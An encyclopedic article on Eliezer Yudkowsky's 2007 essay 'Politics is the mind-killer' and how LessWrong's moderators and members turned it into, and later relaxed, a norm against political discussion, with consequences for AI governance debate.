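# "Politics is the mind-killer": the rationalist norm against politics and its consequences for AI governance

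## The 2007 essay and the community it addressed

"Politics is the mind-killer" is a saying of the rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers, programmers, philosophers and AI researchers who try to reason better and have gathered mostly online since the 2000s. It comes from the title of a short essay that the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 18 February 2007. Yudkowsky advised people who write about rationality to leave current politics out of their examples. Readers turned the title into a slogan, and many took it to support a much wider avoidance norm, the habit of keeping political topics of any kind out of rationalist discussion.

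The norm matters beyond a few websites mainly because the people who held it were among the first to warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. When governments took up AI risk in the 2020s, critics asked whether avoiding politics had left the community unable to practise it.

### The blogs and the movements around them

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in late 2006 whose other leading author was the economist Robin Hanson. The blog covered the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement and what people might do about them. In 2000 Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he had come to believe that a machine smarter than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. In 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where any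 member could post and vote, and the rationalist community grew up around it.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, took shape at about the same time. It shared many members with the rationalist community, and EA donors later funded much of the work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety community of researchers, funders and advocates drew heavily on both groups. The essay's advice on writing blog posts therefore reached many people who would later have to deal with legislators.

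### What Yudkowsky argued

The essay is about five hundred words long and begins, "People go funny in the head when talking about politics." Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation: among the ancestors of modern humans, politics decided who lived and who died, and who got mates, wealth, allies and a good reputation. Someone who argues about the minimum wage today runs no such risk, but still reacts with instincts that evolved when political arguments could be deadly.

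Yudkowsky cited no evidence for his evolutionary explanation. One commenter asked for papers, experiments or models, and offered a simpler hypothesis: people benefit from belonging to a group and sticking with it, whether it is a school class, a sports team or a political party. Another pointed to the Greek city-states, where the wrong allegiance could get a man killed, and a third replied that Greek cities came far too late to count as the environment in which human instincts evolved. Political content could still make people reason worse even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong. Testing that would take experiments, and the essay contains none.

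The essay then describes how people treat evidence once they have taken sides. Yudkowsky reversed the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's description of war as the continuation of politics by other means, and added a phrase that became nearly as well known as the title: "Arguments are soldiers." People engaged in an inquiry can grant the other side a good point and keep their own conclusion, because one consideration seldom settles a question. But if they are fighting a battle, granting the point amounts to stabbing their own troops in the back, so they defend even bad arguments for their side and attack even good arguments against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to arrive at the conclusion one wants. Yudkowsky did not attribute it to stupidity, and his example is a scientist who weighs evidence fairly at work but chants slogans when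 the subject has a party line.

According to LessWrong's *Arguments as soldiers* page, the phrase is another label for an older metaphor, "argument is war", which lies at the core of adversarial debate in law and academia as well as politics. This makes it harder to justify singling politics out. A partial answer is that lawyers also argue every point for their client, but a neutral judge or jury decides the case, whereas in a political argument on a blog everyone argues for a side and no neutral party decides.

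Yudkowsky therefore advised writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics if they possibly could. Writers whose point was about politics itself could use an old case, such as Louis XVI in the French Revolution. Those writing about a live dispute, such as an attempt to ban evolution from school curricula, could discuss it but should not blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers might be Republicans who thought a few rogues were responsible. He added that it made no difference whether the party really was at fault, because his reason for restraint was the health of the community.

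The first commenter was evidently Hanson, since Yudkowsky's reply begins with the name Robin. He agreed that people are more biased about politics than about most subjects but drew nearly the opposite lesson. If bias is so common there, he argued, politics ought to be a rich source of examples for anyone who can study it without "going native". Yudkowsky conceded little but made only a modest claim in reply, that one can point out what is wrong with teaching intelligent design in schools without taking a potshot at "the Republicans" or "big government". Another commenter observed that politics is a rich source of bias in *other* people. This commenter had learned to think critically in law school, on questions that few people have tribal loyalties about, such as what exceptions the rule against hearsay should have and whether the use of a company car counts as taxable income.

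The Louis XVI example drew stronger criticism in the comments. One reader argued that most people know nothing about a historical case obscure enough to leave everyone calm. Worse, the reader said, it is usually obvious which side in the old dispute matches which side in the present one, so people will back their usual side and then claim to have reasoned from a neutral case. This seems right as a criticism of using history lessons to reach political agreement. It weakens the main advice much less, because a writer explaining a point of statistics needs no political example, old or new.

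In the essay, Yudkowsky called politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, but said "it's a terrible domain in which to learn rationality", or to discuss rationality, unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. The advice is about where to learn rationality, and it assumes that people will go on to apply it to politics. He also wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". Nor did he want to adopt the Neutral Point of View, Wikipedia's policy that articles should represent competing views fairly.

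The disclaimer was once more specific. A reader who discussed the essay on LessWrong in 2011 quoted the line with *Overcoming Bias* in place of "we", so Yudkowsky was denying that the blog itself should be apolitical. People later derived that kind of site rule from the essay anyway. Another commenter preserved a sentence now missing from the essay, about the hapless readers who must get through all the angry comments that a political dig provokes. Part of the original motive seems to have been simply that political asides ruin comment threads.

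A footnote adds that Yudkowsky was neither a Republican nor a Democrat. He was open about his political views. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, he traced his "small-l libertarian tendencies" to the long record of government incompetence, indifference and malevolence.

### The Nixon example

Yudkowsky took his example of bad practice from the part of AI research concerned with drawing conclusions that may have to be withdrawn. Such reasoning is usually called "defeasible", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives medical diagnosis as an instance. A doctor concludes that a patient has one disease, then withdraws the conclusion when a new test result comes in. In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows no matter how many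 more are added.

Default logic, which the logician Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, is one way to formalise the idea. A default rule has a condition, a consistency check and a conclusion. For example, a rule about birds lets us conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing known contradicts this. The puzzle that annoyed Yudkowsky uses two such rules.

- If x is a Quaker, and nothing known contradicts x's being a pacifist, conclude that x is a pacifist.
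- If x is a Republican, and nothing known contradicts x's not being a pacifist, conclude that x is not a pacifist.

Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, was both a Quaker and a Republican. If a reasoner applies the Quaker rule first, nothing yet contradicts Nixon's pacifism, so the reasoner concludes that he is a pacifist. The Republican rule then fails its consistency check and yields nothing. Starting with the Republican rule leads to the opposite conclusion and blocks the Quaker rule, even though the facts are the same. *Non-Monotonic Logic*, an encyclopedia article, describes two responses. A "credulous" reasoner endorses one of the conclusions, and a "skeptical" reasoner endorses neither.

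Yudkowsky misstated the puzzle slightly. He wrote that *all* Quakers are pacifists and that *all* Republicans are not, premises that contradict each other once Nixon belongs to both groups. The puzzle only works with "usually" or "by and large", as at least one commenter pointed out.

His complaint holds despite the slip. He asked why anyone would choose this example, unless to stir up readers' political feelings or to make Republicans unwelcome in AI courses. The same literature has an example that teaches the central lesson, that new information can defeat a reasonable conclusion, without stirring up anyone. Birds usually fly, but penguins are birds that do not. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

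The penguin example does not teach everything the Nixon example does. All penguins are birds, so the rule about penguins is more specific and overrides the rule about birds. Quakers and Republicans overlap, but neither group contains the other, so neither rule is more specific and the conflict remains unresolved. An equally dull example can show this kind of conflict too. Library books usually have worn covers and books printed this month usually do not, so the two rules conflict for a library book printed this month. This example has the same structure as the Nixon one and won't trouble students.

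A reader in 2011 doubted that the original Nixon example offended Republicans, since most people are not pacifists and don't think less of others for not being pacifists. Someone else pointed out that Nixon's opponents had used his Quaker background to accuse him of hypocrisy during the Vietnam War, so the puzzle repeated an old campaign charge, whatever its author intended. The same reader added that an example can distract without insulting anybody, which is the more defensible half of Yudkowsky's point. The other half, his guess that the puzzle's author could not resist a dig at a hated party, has no evidence behind it. Nixon may have been chosen simply because he was very famous and fit both rules.

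### The title and the companion essays

The title adapts a line from *Dune*, Frank Herbert's 1965 science fiction novel, in which characters steady themselves by reciting a litany that includes the words "Fear is the mind-killer." Yudkowsky replaced fear with politics. The adaptation is catchy but inexact, because Herbert's litany is a technique for facing fear and letting it pass rather than avoiding it. The phrase does not appear in the body of the essay, and many people who later used it as a slogan knew only the title and had not seen the essay's qualifications.

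Yudkowsky's other essays from those months make the narrower reading even more plausible. In *A Fable of Science and Politics*, from December 2006, he recalled the Blues and Greens of the Roman Empire, fans of rival chariot teams who murdered one another in riots. He then imagined an underground society split along the same colours over taxes, marriage law and the colour of a sky no one has seen. Six explorers in turn reach the surface and find that the sky is blue. One Blue declares the truce over, and a tolerant Blue professor resolves to block the passage. Only the last explorer, Ferris, notes the colour and goes off to look around. "Blue" and "Green" became the community's usual names for any two parties.

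*Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, from 3 March 2007, starts with Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell banned products. Yudkowsky remarked that some poorly educated mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" there and die, and was surprised when people took this as an argument for regulation. He had meant it as a prediction, which supporters of the shops ought to accept too. The evidence on a question of simple fact, such as whether life arose by natural selection, should favor one side because the question has one right answer. But a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason for them to be all good or all bad. He also warned against the opposite habit of choosing a midpoint between the two positions that get the most airtime.

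*Blue or Green on Regulation?* followed twelve days later. According to summaries by LessWrong readers, it extends the thought to both camps, arguing that the free market does crush people who don't deserve it, that regulators are fallible and have poor incentives, and that the task is to find the least bad trade-off case by case. One summary mentions Burch's Law, which says that if people have a right to be stupid, the market will supply as much stupidity as it can sell. Yudkowsky's point was that one can believe this without using it as an argument for regulation.

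Both March essays deal with how far the state should regulate markets, a highly contested political question, and both appeared within four weeks of the advice to avoid needless political examples. Yudkowsky plainly did not think he had forbidden the subject. LessWrong nevertheless filed the fable and *Policy Debates* in a sequence titled *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, described as a series on the ways politics damages people's sanity. That framing sounds much more like a warning to avoid politics.

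### Four meanings of "politics"

Yudkowsky never defined the word, and people who argue about the slogan often mean different things by it.

Sometimes they mean party loyalty, as in cheering for Democrats or Republicans, Blues or Greens. The essay is about this kind of politics. Its comparison of arguments to soldiers, its discussion of political digs and its Nixon puzzle all concern people who support a side and know which arguments belong to it.

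"Politics" can also mean policy questions, such as whether a law should require AI companies to test their models before release. A person can study such a question without caring which party sponsors the bill. Yudkowsky had a mixed attitude to these questions. His first example of people becoming irrational was the minimum wage, which is a policy question, yet he wanted people to reason about such questions and did so himself in March. The danger he described arises when a position on a policy becomes a sign of loyalty to one side, which can happen even if the question began with no link to any party.

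Politics also includes who decides, who depends on whom, and who can safely disagree within any group, such as a company, a research institute or an online forum. The essay does not discuss these power relations, though its evolutionary account of allies and reputations fits a small group better than a national election. One commenter argued that the same bias appears wherever being wrong lowers a person's status, and that the pressure grows with the size of the audience and is worst for recognised experts, whose standing depends on being right. If so, a forum cannot escape the problem by banning talk of elections. Another commenter called the aim of avoiding politics naive, arguing that everyone is involved in politics and that denying it is itself a political ideology.

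Finally, people use "politics" to mean the pursuit of power, such as running for office, lobbying, raising money for candidates, or building a coalition that can pass a law. The essay doesn't discuss this. Its advice is for people who write and argue, and someone could follow all of it on their blog and still canvass voters.

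## How advice about examples became a forum rule, and how the rule loosened

LessWrong began in February 2009 without any rule against politics. Yudkowsky's welcome page for the new site, *About Less Wrong* (2009), explains the voting system and forbids no subject, but it lists the 2007 essay first among its sample posts. The page was later edited, so the list may have been added after the site began, but for years a newcomer who read the samples in order started with a warning about politics.

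Members enforced the norm by voting. Each vote changed a comment's score by one point and a main-site post's score by ten. The software collapsed comments that fell to −3, and Yudkowsky warned that most readers would never see them. Members needed 20 points to publish on the main site, and a newcomer could lose that many if a single post drew two more downvotes than upvotes. Members whose comments were repeatedly voted down were expected to change their approach or go elsewhere, or moderators might start deleting what they wrote. A few members who disliked political posts could therefore take many points from the people who wrote them, without any action by a moderator.

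At first the site also banned discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could match people at any mental task. The day after that ban ended, a member called ciphergoth asked in *The mind-killer* (2009) why a community so worried about human extinction said so little about preventing it. Ciphergoth thought part of the reason was that everyone was tired of political arguments online, and nearly everything one could do about existential risk involved politics because it meant changing the decisions of officials, businesses or large numbers of people.

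Many of the replies were discouraging. The cryptographer Hal Finney compared an interest in politics to an interest in sports or films, and thought people who believed their political opinions mattered were mostly deceiving themselves. Another commenter agreed that politics was a poor use of the site's time, but had always taken the posting policies to allow a really new policy idea. One commenter disagreed, arguing that governments decide how to spend enormous sums, so getting involved in politics might be a good way to win support for work on existential risk.

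Before long, members were using the title as a rebuke. An early complaint, *Politics is a fact of life*, described people downvoting anything with a political subtext and remarking that politics is the mind-killer. The member who wrote it accepted that politics was dangerous to clear thinking but objected to leaving the matter there. Someone replied with a challenge to link to one political discussion on the site that had gone well.

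Others in the thread tried to say what the norm covered. One commenter took "politics" to mean election races and bad opinion polls, and would not automatically have downvoted a serious analysis of a study by the policy institute RAND. Another asked how the site defined the word, since choosing the goals of a superintelligent machine would be a larger political act than any health-care law. Someone replied that nobody had defined it, that building such a machine would be very political, and that members had discussed it many times with only "some minor injuries". The norm presumably didn't apply to AI because no party yet had a position on it. One commenter worried that views on the future of AI could later become tied to party loyalties, just as Americans who favoured health-care reform also tended to favour gay marriage, although neither view follows from the other.

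### The politics threads of 2012

On 26 January 2012 the member thomblake proposed relaxing the norm in a post titled *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. Thomblake quoted the essay's closing paragraph to show that Yudkowsky had never meant to ban political speech, and attributed the norm to "unintentional creep", perhaps by only a few people, including thomblake.

Several members accepted this history but wanted to keep the norm anyway. One wrote that the essay had not even been official policy at Overcoming Bias, but fully agreed with Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon and later became a moderator, in endorsing the norm that grew out of it. This commenter described the norm as a scale of increasing disincentives rather than a ban, with more leeway for members of high standing. The commenter added that the community could still discuss politics if it ever really needed to,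 for example if a bill before the US Congress would regulate research on friendly AI, or if Vladimir Putin made it mandatory for Russians to have their bodies frozen after death.

Another commenter complained that a vocal part of the site treated feminism, the purpose of juries and the choice between democracy and authoritarianism as off limits, as well as the Republican primary. The commenter wanted a thread for political theory. Sceptics predicted that people who met in such a thread would label each other Blue or Green and carry the labels into every other discussion. One proposed remedy was for everyone to use a separate pseudonym there.

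A member called OrphanWilde ran the experiment later that year, in *Is Politics the Mindkiller* (2012), after someone had called the norm stupid. Every top-level comment had to introduce an argument, and replies had to address it. OrphanWilde asked readers to upvote any argument that convinced them in its context, even if they knew a good rebuttal, then post the rebuttal, and to upvote both if both were convincing. OrphanWilde also asked people to attack bad arguments for their own side, and opened with an argument against abortion despite not opposing abortion.

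Members then argued about organ markets, executions, fraternity hazing and economic planning. One reader reported learning as much about the ethics of organ donation in ten minutes as in an ordinary two-hour argument, and feeling a lot better afterwards. OrphanWilde got a link to a fuller version of the abortion argument and came to suspect that LessWrong members dislike being told how to vote. The post's full title fairly calls the test inconclusive. Everyone knew it was a test, as OrphanWilde admitted. In addition, only people willing to discuss politics took part, and nobody compared the thread with an ordinary one.

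The thread is better evidence of how the norm worked. When someone asked whether discussing politics broke the rules, another member answered that no moderator had ever ruled on it and that the norm had simply arisen, partly because of the essay. Another commenter pointed out that members were downvoting anything that looked like a current policy issue, which went far beyond Yudkowsky's advice against gratuitous digs. The commenter thought the downvotes made political thinking worse, because people who felt attacked responded in kind.

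A poll favoured more threads, and *Politics Discussion Thread August 2012* followed. The organiser dropped the earlier limits on how far members should vote a comment up or down, which hadn't worked, and asked people to discuss issues rather than parties and to read the 2007 essay first if they hadn't already. One participant acknowledged the rule about parties, then made fun of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, conceding that the other candidate was no less sad, only more boring. Another warned against trusting polls posted late in a politics thread, since most people still reading would be those who liked politics and didn't think the thread had failed.

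Outside these threads, readers still reacted badly to politically charged topics, even on matters of scientific fact. In the site's 2012 survey, the median reader put the probability of human-caused global warming at 90%, roughly in line with the scientific consensus. Yet posts that mentioned global warming often drew negative reactions, according to *Only You Can Prevent Your Mind From Getting Killed By Politics* (2013). The 2013 post compares these reactions to those of readers who took Yudkowsky's remark about Dr. Snakeoil for an argument for regulation.

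### The frontpage and the personal blog

In 2017 a new team began rebuilding the site and put the norm in writing. The *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* prohibit some things, such as threats, harassment and spam, and list others to keep to a minimum. Politics appears twice among the latter, under matters of fleeting importance, such as what a politician has been doing lately (item 2.3), and under "hot-button political issues" (item 2.4). The team argued that hot-button issues spread so fast that they crowd out everything else, that strong feelings make it harder to agree or to practise reasoning, and that people usually raise these issues because of passing news. It quoted the essay's line about politics being a terrible domain in which to learn rationality. It declined to define "hot-button" because it did not want members arguing about what counted.

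One reader noticed that the wording no longer discouraged politics in general. Another approved of the narrower wording, because economics and alternative voting methods seemed to them like useful material for the site, whereas a post about race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be exceptional.

None of this applied to members' personal blogs on LessWrong, where they could write about anything. The homepage shows frontpage posts to everyone by default but personal posts only to readers who change a setting, though anyone can subscribe to a particular author. Writing about politics therefore mostly meant having fewer readers, whereas under the old system it meant losing points. Moderators decide which posts go on the frontpage, considering both the post and the comments it is likely to attract. If the argument on a personal post turns very controversial, they can also keep its comments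 out of the homepage's feed of recent discussion, mainly so that it isn't the first thing newcomers see.

The moderators tightened this arrangement for the 2020 US presidential election. In *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, posted on 29 January, they warned that election posts might disappear from the homepage, the recent-discussion feed and the page that lists all posts. Members could still write them on their personal blogs. The notice borrows the blogger Ben Landau-Taylor's comparison of election politics to a swarm of locusts that returns every four years and is too big to defeat, although people can keep some fields clear.

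The moderators gave three reasons. The first was that political examples make it harder to discuss an idea and to agree on the right abstraction. The second was that they attract the wrong crowd. In the notice's hypothetical example, people who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics join a forum and at first discuss only rationality. If they start discussing politics, they attract people who care 60% about rationality and 40% about politics, and the process may reinforce itself. The third reason was that people who want to avoid politics, because it bores them or they fear for their reputations, will leave.

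The notice concedes that the essay had turned into a norm "a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". Commenters disagreed about what the norm had been at the previous election, in 2016. One recalled basically a ban, at a time before the site had personal blogs. Another remembered no hard ban, had found some election talk in the archives, and thought members had voluntarily followed an unwritten rule. The second account fits what members had said in 2012.

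### How the essay shrank to its title

The best-known account of how this happened is Arnold's *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, from January 2021. He was a moderator by then, and in 2025 he proposed an organised political bloc. He counted four claims in the 2007 essay: the one in its title and three pieces of practical advice that follow from it, about choosing examples and leaving out digs.

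Arnold added that not everyone read the essay, and those who did didn't retain all of its nuance. They remembered "Politics is the mindkiller" and repeated it to their friends, some of whom heard it as "politics == boo" ("==" means "equals" in many programming languages). LessWrong ended up with a vague norm against politics of any kind. Arnold wasn't sure whether the norm had been good or bad. He republished the essay's text under a new title so that people would have a short phrase for the practical advice too.

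Arnold's account explains why people who hadn't read the essay misunderstood it, but it explains less well why the norm lasted among those who had. In 2012, members quoted Yudkowsky's disclaimer to one another and still defended the wider norm, because they found the site calmer without politics. Some were glad not to know how the others voted. The short title probably spread the norm, but many members also wanted it.

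A commenter on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* added politeness as another cause. When someone wants to talk about politics but plainly lacks the skill to do it well, saying that politics kills everyone's mind is more polite than telling them so. The commenter suspected that this "doublespeak" did harm, because members paid less attention to how skilled people really were and the site sometimes failed to keep out people it should have. When someone asked for examples, another member mentioned users who arrive, post only about politics, and have to be discouraged with downvotes. The questioner replied that this didn't obviously support the claim. The example does show that members had a reason to want a polite phrase, but nobody in the exchange gave a case where using one did harm.

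### The Covid exception

Most of the discussion under Arnold's post was instead about the site's treatment of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was writing long weekly reviews of the pandemic. The reviews were full of data, practical advice and scorn for public officials. Under the guidelines, they belonged on his personal blog because they followed the news and took sides on hot-button issues, but the moderators put them on the frontpage.

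In March 2020 the moderators encouraged posts about Covid. Readers then complained that it had become difficult to talk about anything else, and in May the moderators largely stopped promoting Covid posts, including Mowshowitz's. They promoted one of his updates in October. In December Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, announced an exception to the frontpage guidelines for Mowshowitz's weekly updates, citing rising case counts and the approaching holidays. The exception did not cover other Covid posts, and was to end when cases fell substantially or the moderators found another reason to stop.

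A persistent objector cited examples of what the exception had allowed. One update called for the "delenda" of the World Health Organization, using the Latin for "must be destroyed". Another ranked New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, as the second-worst person. The objector welcomed factual posts about Covid and didn't much mind political ones that tried to be fair, but resented that calmer writers stayed off the frontpage while Mowshowitz appeared on it. To the objector, it looked as if heated rhetoric had become a condition of entry and the rules bound everyone except "the gold-star club members".

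Habryka, one of the moderators, agreed that the posts were "definitely violating" the guidelines. He argued that most news-driven Covid posts did not belong on the frontpage, but that admitting one popular, regular and comprehensive series was a simple rule. Another moderator trusted Mowshowitz's work and feared for the health of members who lacked good information. This moderator called the decision a judgement call that did some harm to the norms around politics. A third shared the objector's discomfort. The moderators had persuaded Mowshowitz to tone down the worst passages, but he found it about ten times easier to write in his natural style, and if they pushed harder they might get no updates at all.

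One reader defended the posts on different grounds, saying that they were overtly political but that the dispute was between people who wanted an emergency response and people who wanted business as usual, which had little to do with left and right. This probably didn't satisfy the objector, who had proposed a rule that would allow topics with political implications but exclude "gray tribe op-eds on American politics". The "gray tribe" is the community's name for its own libertarian-leaning, technical subculture, as distinct from the Democratic and Republican ones. The objector added that AI safety was political too.

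The objector also doubted that the exception helped anyone. They argued that members who trusted Mowshowitz would find his posts anyway, so the frontpage mainly affected how LessWrong looked to outsiders. The moderators had better evidence on this point. They had heard from people who missed the updates and wished they had seen them, and one participant in the thread was surprised to learn that the site had a button for showing personal posts. That evidence supports improving the button, but it doesn't explain why a calm article about Covid had to stay on a personal blog while a sarcastic one went to the frontpage.

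The moderators considered fixing the system instead of making exceptions. One idea was to rank personal posts as if they had 50 fewer points, so that a post that reliably earned 75 or more would still reach everybody, whatever its subject. Another was to make the button easier to find.

### From "not political" to "timeless"

In August 2021, in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (Raemon, 2021), Arnold asked members who wanted to discuss politics to read a set of posts first and to be especially careful and charitable. Posts driven by recent news would get little visibility. New users who had come to weigh in on a current dispute should write about other things until they had a better feel for the site. The commenter in January thought the slogan had been hiding a judgment that some people were not ready for politics, and Arnold came close to saying so openly.

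The moderators disagreed about what the frontpage rule was for. When one moderator promoted a political post, Arnold moved it back to its author's personal blog. He explained that the published guidance still told people to avoid political topics, but that Habryka and another moderator, Ruby Bloom, now preferred to ask whether a post was timeless, meaning whether its question would still matter in ten years. As Arnold understood it, Habryka believed that this had always been the intention, and that it had been distorted into the wording about politics as people passed it on. If so, the moderators' guidance, like the advice in Yudkowsky's essay, had become a broader rule against politics than was originally intended.

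The choice of test matters in practice. A plainly political essay on whether minimum wages reduce employment could pass as timeless, because economists will probably still be debating the question in ten years. A report on this week's new AI model fails the timeless test even if it has no political content. Arnold saw some appeal in the timeless test but held the minority view that the rule against politics was too important in practice to give up. He thought political posts on the frontpage drew newcomers into the comments before they had absorbed the site's habits, and that this had already happened under the post he moved.

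### AI policy becomes an ordinary subject

LessWrong's manager later recalled that the site's moderators stopped discouraging posts about US politics in about 2021 or 2022, because politics had become more relevant to what many members were trying to achieve. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislatures were soon considering bills on AI. In 2012, a commenter had used such bills as a far-fetched example of a good enough reason to talk politics.

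The frontpage rule did not fit this new subject well. Mowshowitz had moved from Covid to AI and was writing long newsletters about it that included plenty of policy. Because the newsletters followed the news, the moderators kept them on his personal blog. One moderator was content with that but worried that the label "personal" made them seem less important than they were, and considered other names for the two categories, such as "frontpage and backpage" or "major league and minor league".

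The share of LessWrong now devoted to AI policy is uncertain. In April 2025 a member asked why the site didn't pay more attention to AI governance and public outreach. A commenter rejected the premise, guessing that about 15% of all submissions were on those subjects and that only technical alignment research was more popular. The commenter then checked a list of posts with the site's "AI" tag to see which were substantially about governance, and judged that 34% clearly were and another 12% might be.

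The member who had asked the question judged the same list by titles alone and got 12 to 15%. That member wanted to count only posts directly about AI policy, while the commenter included any post with a bearing on it, such as Mowshowitz's newsletters. The percentages fit a sample of about 32 posts, and even if those were a random draw, the 34% would have a margin of error of around 16 points either way. Both figures cover only AI-tagged posts. For the whole site, the commenter guessed 10 to 20%, without a count. Even the lowest of these figures means that members were routinely writing about AI policy.

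As of 2026, members may write about US politics on LessWrong, including party politics, but a political post reaches the frontpage only if its author has tried hard to keep it timeless and nonpartisan. The older understanding persists. One member asked others not even to imply that a LessWrong reader would naturally prefer one American party and, when challenged, linked to the 2007 essay. The challenger, who had read it, answered that it warns against unnecessary digs but doesn't forbid discussing which party is doing more harm to the things readers care about. The current rule allows that discussion, but it would most likely appear on someone's personal blog.

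## The case for keeping politics out of a forum that teaches reasoning

Some members defended the avoidance norm simply because LessWrong was calmer without politics. Others based their case on how people learn, what they pay attention to, whom a forum attracts and how little one reader can do about national politics. Any of these arguments can fail without weakening the others.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who posted on LessWrong as Yvain and later started the blog Slate Star Codex, made several of the arguments for keeping politics out. He was an odd person to make them, since he wrote about politics constantly and, as one commenter told him, hadn't yet imploded.

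### Mistakes that bring no feedback

Yudkowsky called politics a terrible domain for learning rationality because people defend their side. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *Politics is hard mode*, a LessWrong post from July 2014, Alexander added that a person who reasons badly about politics can go on doing it for life and "just think everyone else is wrong". By contrast, someone who fails at a video game on a hard setting knows it and can switch to an easier one, and someone who drives with their eyes closed and hits a tree learns to keep them open.

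A student who gets a probability puzzle wrong can find out in a minute, but people rarely find out that they were wrong about politics. If a government raises the minimum wage and employment falls, supporters can blame a recession, and nobody can rerun the year without the increase.

The feedback that political writers do get may make them worse. In *Why Do I Suck?*, a later essay about his own blogging, Alexander tried to explain why so many clever writers turn into "partisan hacks" once they become famous. Tens of thousands of people praise them whenever they repeat the party line. He guessed from watching other writers that this praise gradually changes their thinking without their noticing, but he offered no data.

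Politics provides some feedback, since people can write down election forecasts and check them against the results. Slow feedback would equally be a reason to keep out the philosophy of mind and the distant future of AI, two popular subjects on LessWrong in which people discover their mistakes no faster. Politics is presumably a worse training ground because it combines slow correction with strong loyalty. Experiments can test how much loyalty distorts reasoning, but slow correction would make politics hard for a beginner to learn from even if the distortion were small.

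### What politics crowds out

Time spent debating politics is unavailable for other questions. The 2013 LessWrong post *Privileging the Question* applies this point to questions in the news, such as whether gay marriage should be legal, whether Congress should pass stricter gun laws and whether immigration policy should change. The media probably choose such questions because they attract viewers, which doesn't make them the most important questions even within politics. A reader can reason flawlessly about gun control without asking where the question came from or whether reducing existential risk deserves the time more. The post suggests asking, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?", to which the honest answer is often "nothing" for the worst examples.

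The post makes an exception for curiosity about mathematics and science, and a commenter asked why this shouldn't extend to politics. The post's author doubted that people were really curious about gay marriage or gun control. Someone else was curious about them, or at least about related questions, such as when prohibition reduces the use of a product and what happens when a society changes an old institution. The author advised discussing those general questions instead of the specific ones. This sensible compromise would allow a good deal of political science on the site.

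Alexander had figures on what readers prefer. In the 2014 thread, he reported the median page views for different kinds of post on Slate Star Codex that year. Posts on charity and statistics had the fewest, followed by transhumanism and rationality, and then politics, all clustered around 3,000. Posts on race and gender had about 8,000. Very controversial political rants, which he tagged "things i will regret writing", had about 16,000, roughly five times as many as posts on rationality.

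Because these are medians, one or two widely shared posts can't explain the gap. The figures are good evidence that controversy attracted readers to this blog, but weaker evidence that politics in general did, since ordinary political posts did only a little better than posts on rationality. That favours a narrow rule against hot-button issues over a broad rule against discussing policy.

The figures also can't show whether anyone reasoned badly, because they only count how often a page was opened. They come from one writer, whose angriest posts may also have been his liveliest or the ones his critics shared most. They don't show that the rants took readers away from anything, since some people may have come for a rant and then stayed to read about statistics.

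Alexander thought LessWrong followed the same pattern. A basic introduction to misogyny and "mansplaining" had drawn almost twice as many comments as a philosophy of mind post he considered brilliant, and more than three times as many as a heavily researched guide to beating procrastination. A reader checked the votes and found that the introduction had the fewest upvotes of the three and the lowest share of positive votes. The reader suggested that comment counts might measure disagreement, because someone who agrees with a post and sees their view already represented has little reason to comment.

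Better evidence of crowding out comes from a Reddit forum where Alexander's readers discussed his blog. As he tells it in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019), Trump, gender, race and similar subjects began to take over. The moderators confined them to a single thread, and most of the forum went back to cognitive science, medicine and other calmer subjects. Alexander gives no counts, and there was no comparison forum without the rule, but the sequence he describes is what crowding out would produce. The moderators moved politics without banning it, much as LessWrong did when it left political posts on personal blogs.

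### Who comes to argue

Moving political discussion into one thread did not reduce it. The thread soon had thousands of comments a week, some from people who came from elsewhere on Reddit and had never heard of the blog, and it became a community with its own members and norms. LessWrong's moderators feared roughly this in 2020, when they warned that political discussion would attract people who cared more about politics.

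Alexander had made the same argument in 2014 with an analogy. A meetup group in a rough part of town considers recruiting hardened gangsters, who know a lot about gang violence and could protect everyone. But their presence would make the group a likelier target, and the next argument about which soda to buy might turn violent. He thought that recruiting very political people would similarly bring attacks from outside and quarrels within. As an example of the quarrels, he cited Eugene, a LessWrong member who had downvoted opponents en masse. The site took years to detect and resolve the problem, and Alexander thought the downvoting had probably driven good people away. He doubted that anyone would do that over a disagreement about the charity evaluator GiveWell.

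He had expected the Reddit thread to go badly, and it "kind of did", with flame wars, point-scoring and fanatics. But it also produced impressive analysis and changed a few minds. In his reader survey, 51% of its participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre, so it did bring opponents together. Participants praised it warmly, although people who stayed for years were likely to. A successor forum is more guarded. According to the introduction to its *Culture War Roundup for the week of December 11, 2023* (2023), such arguments produce much heat and little light, and deeply entrenched people seldom change their minds.

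Hostility from outside ended the original thread. Critics called it a neo-Nazi forum and then called Alexander, who is Jewish and usually votes Democratic, a neo-Nazi too. Someone phoned the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. He had a nervous breakdown and asked the moderators to close the thread. He acknowledged that some of the harassment was a response to his own writing.

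Alexander concluded that moderation could not have prevented this. Volunteers easily removed spam, slurs and abuse, but people still argued politely for views that outsiders found intolerable. Even if such comments were 1% of the total, he wrote, they would be all that outsiders heard about. A forum therefore has a reason to avoid politics even if its members discuss it well.

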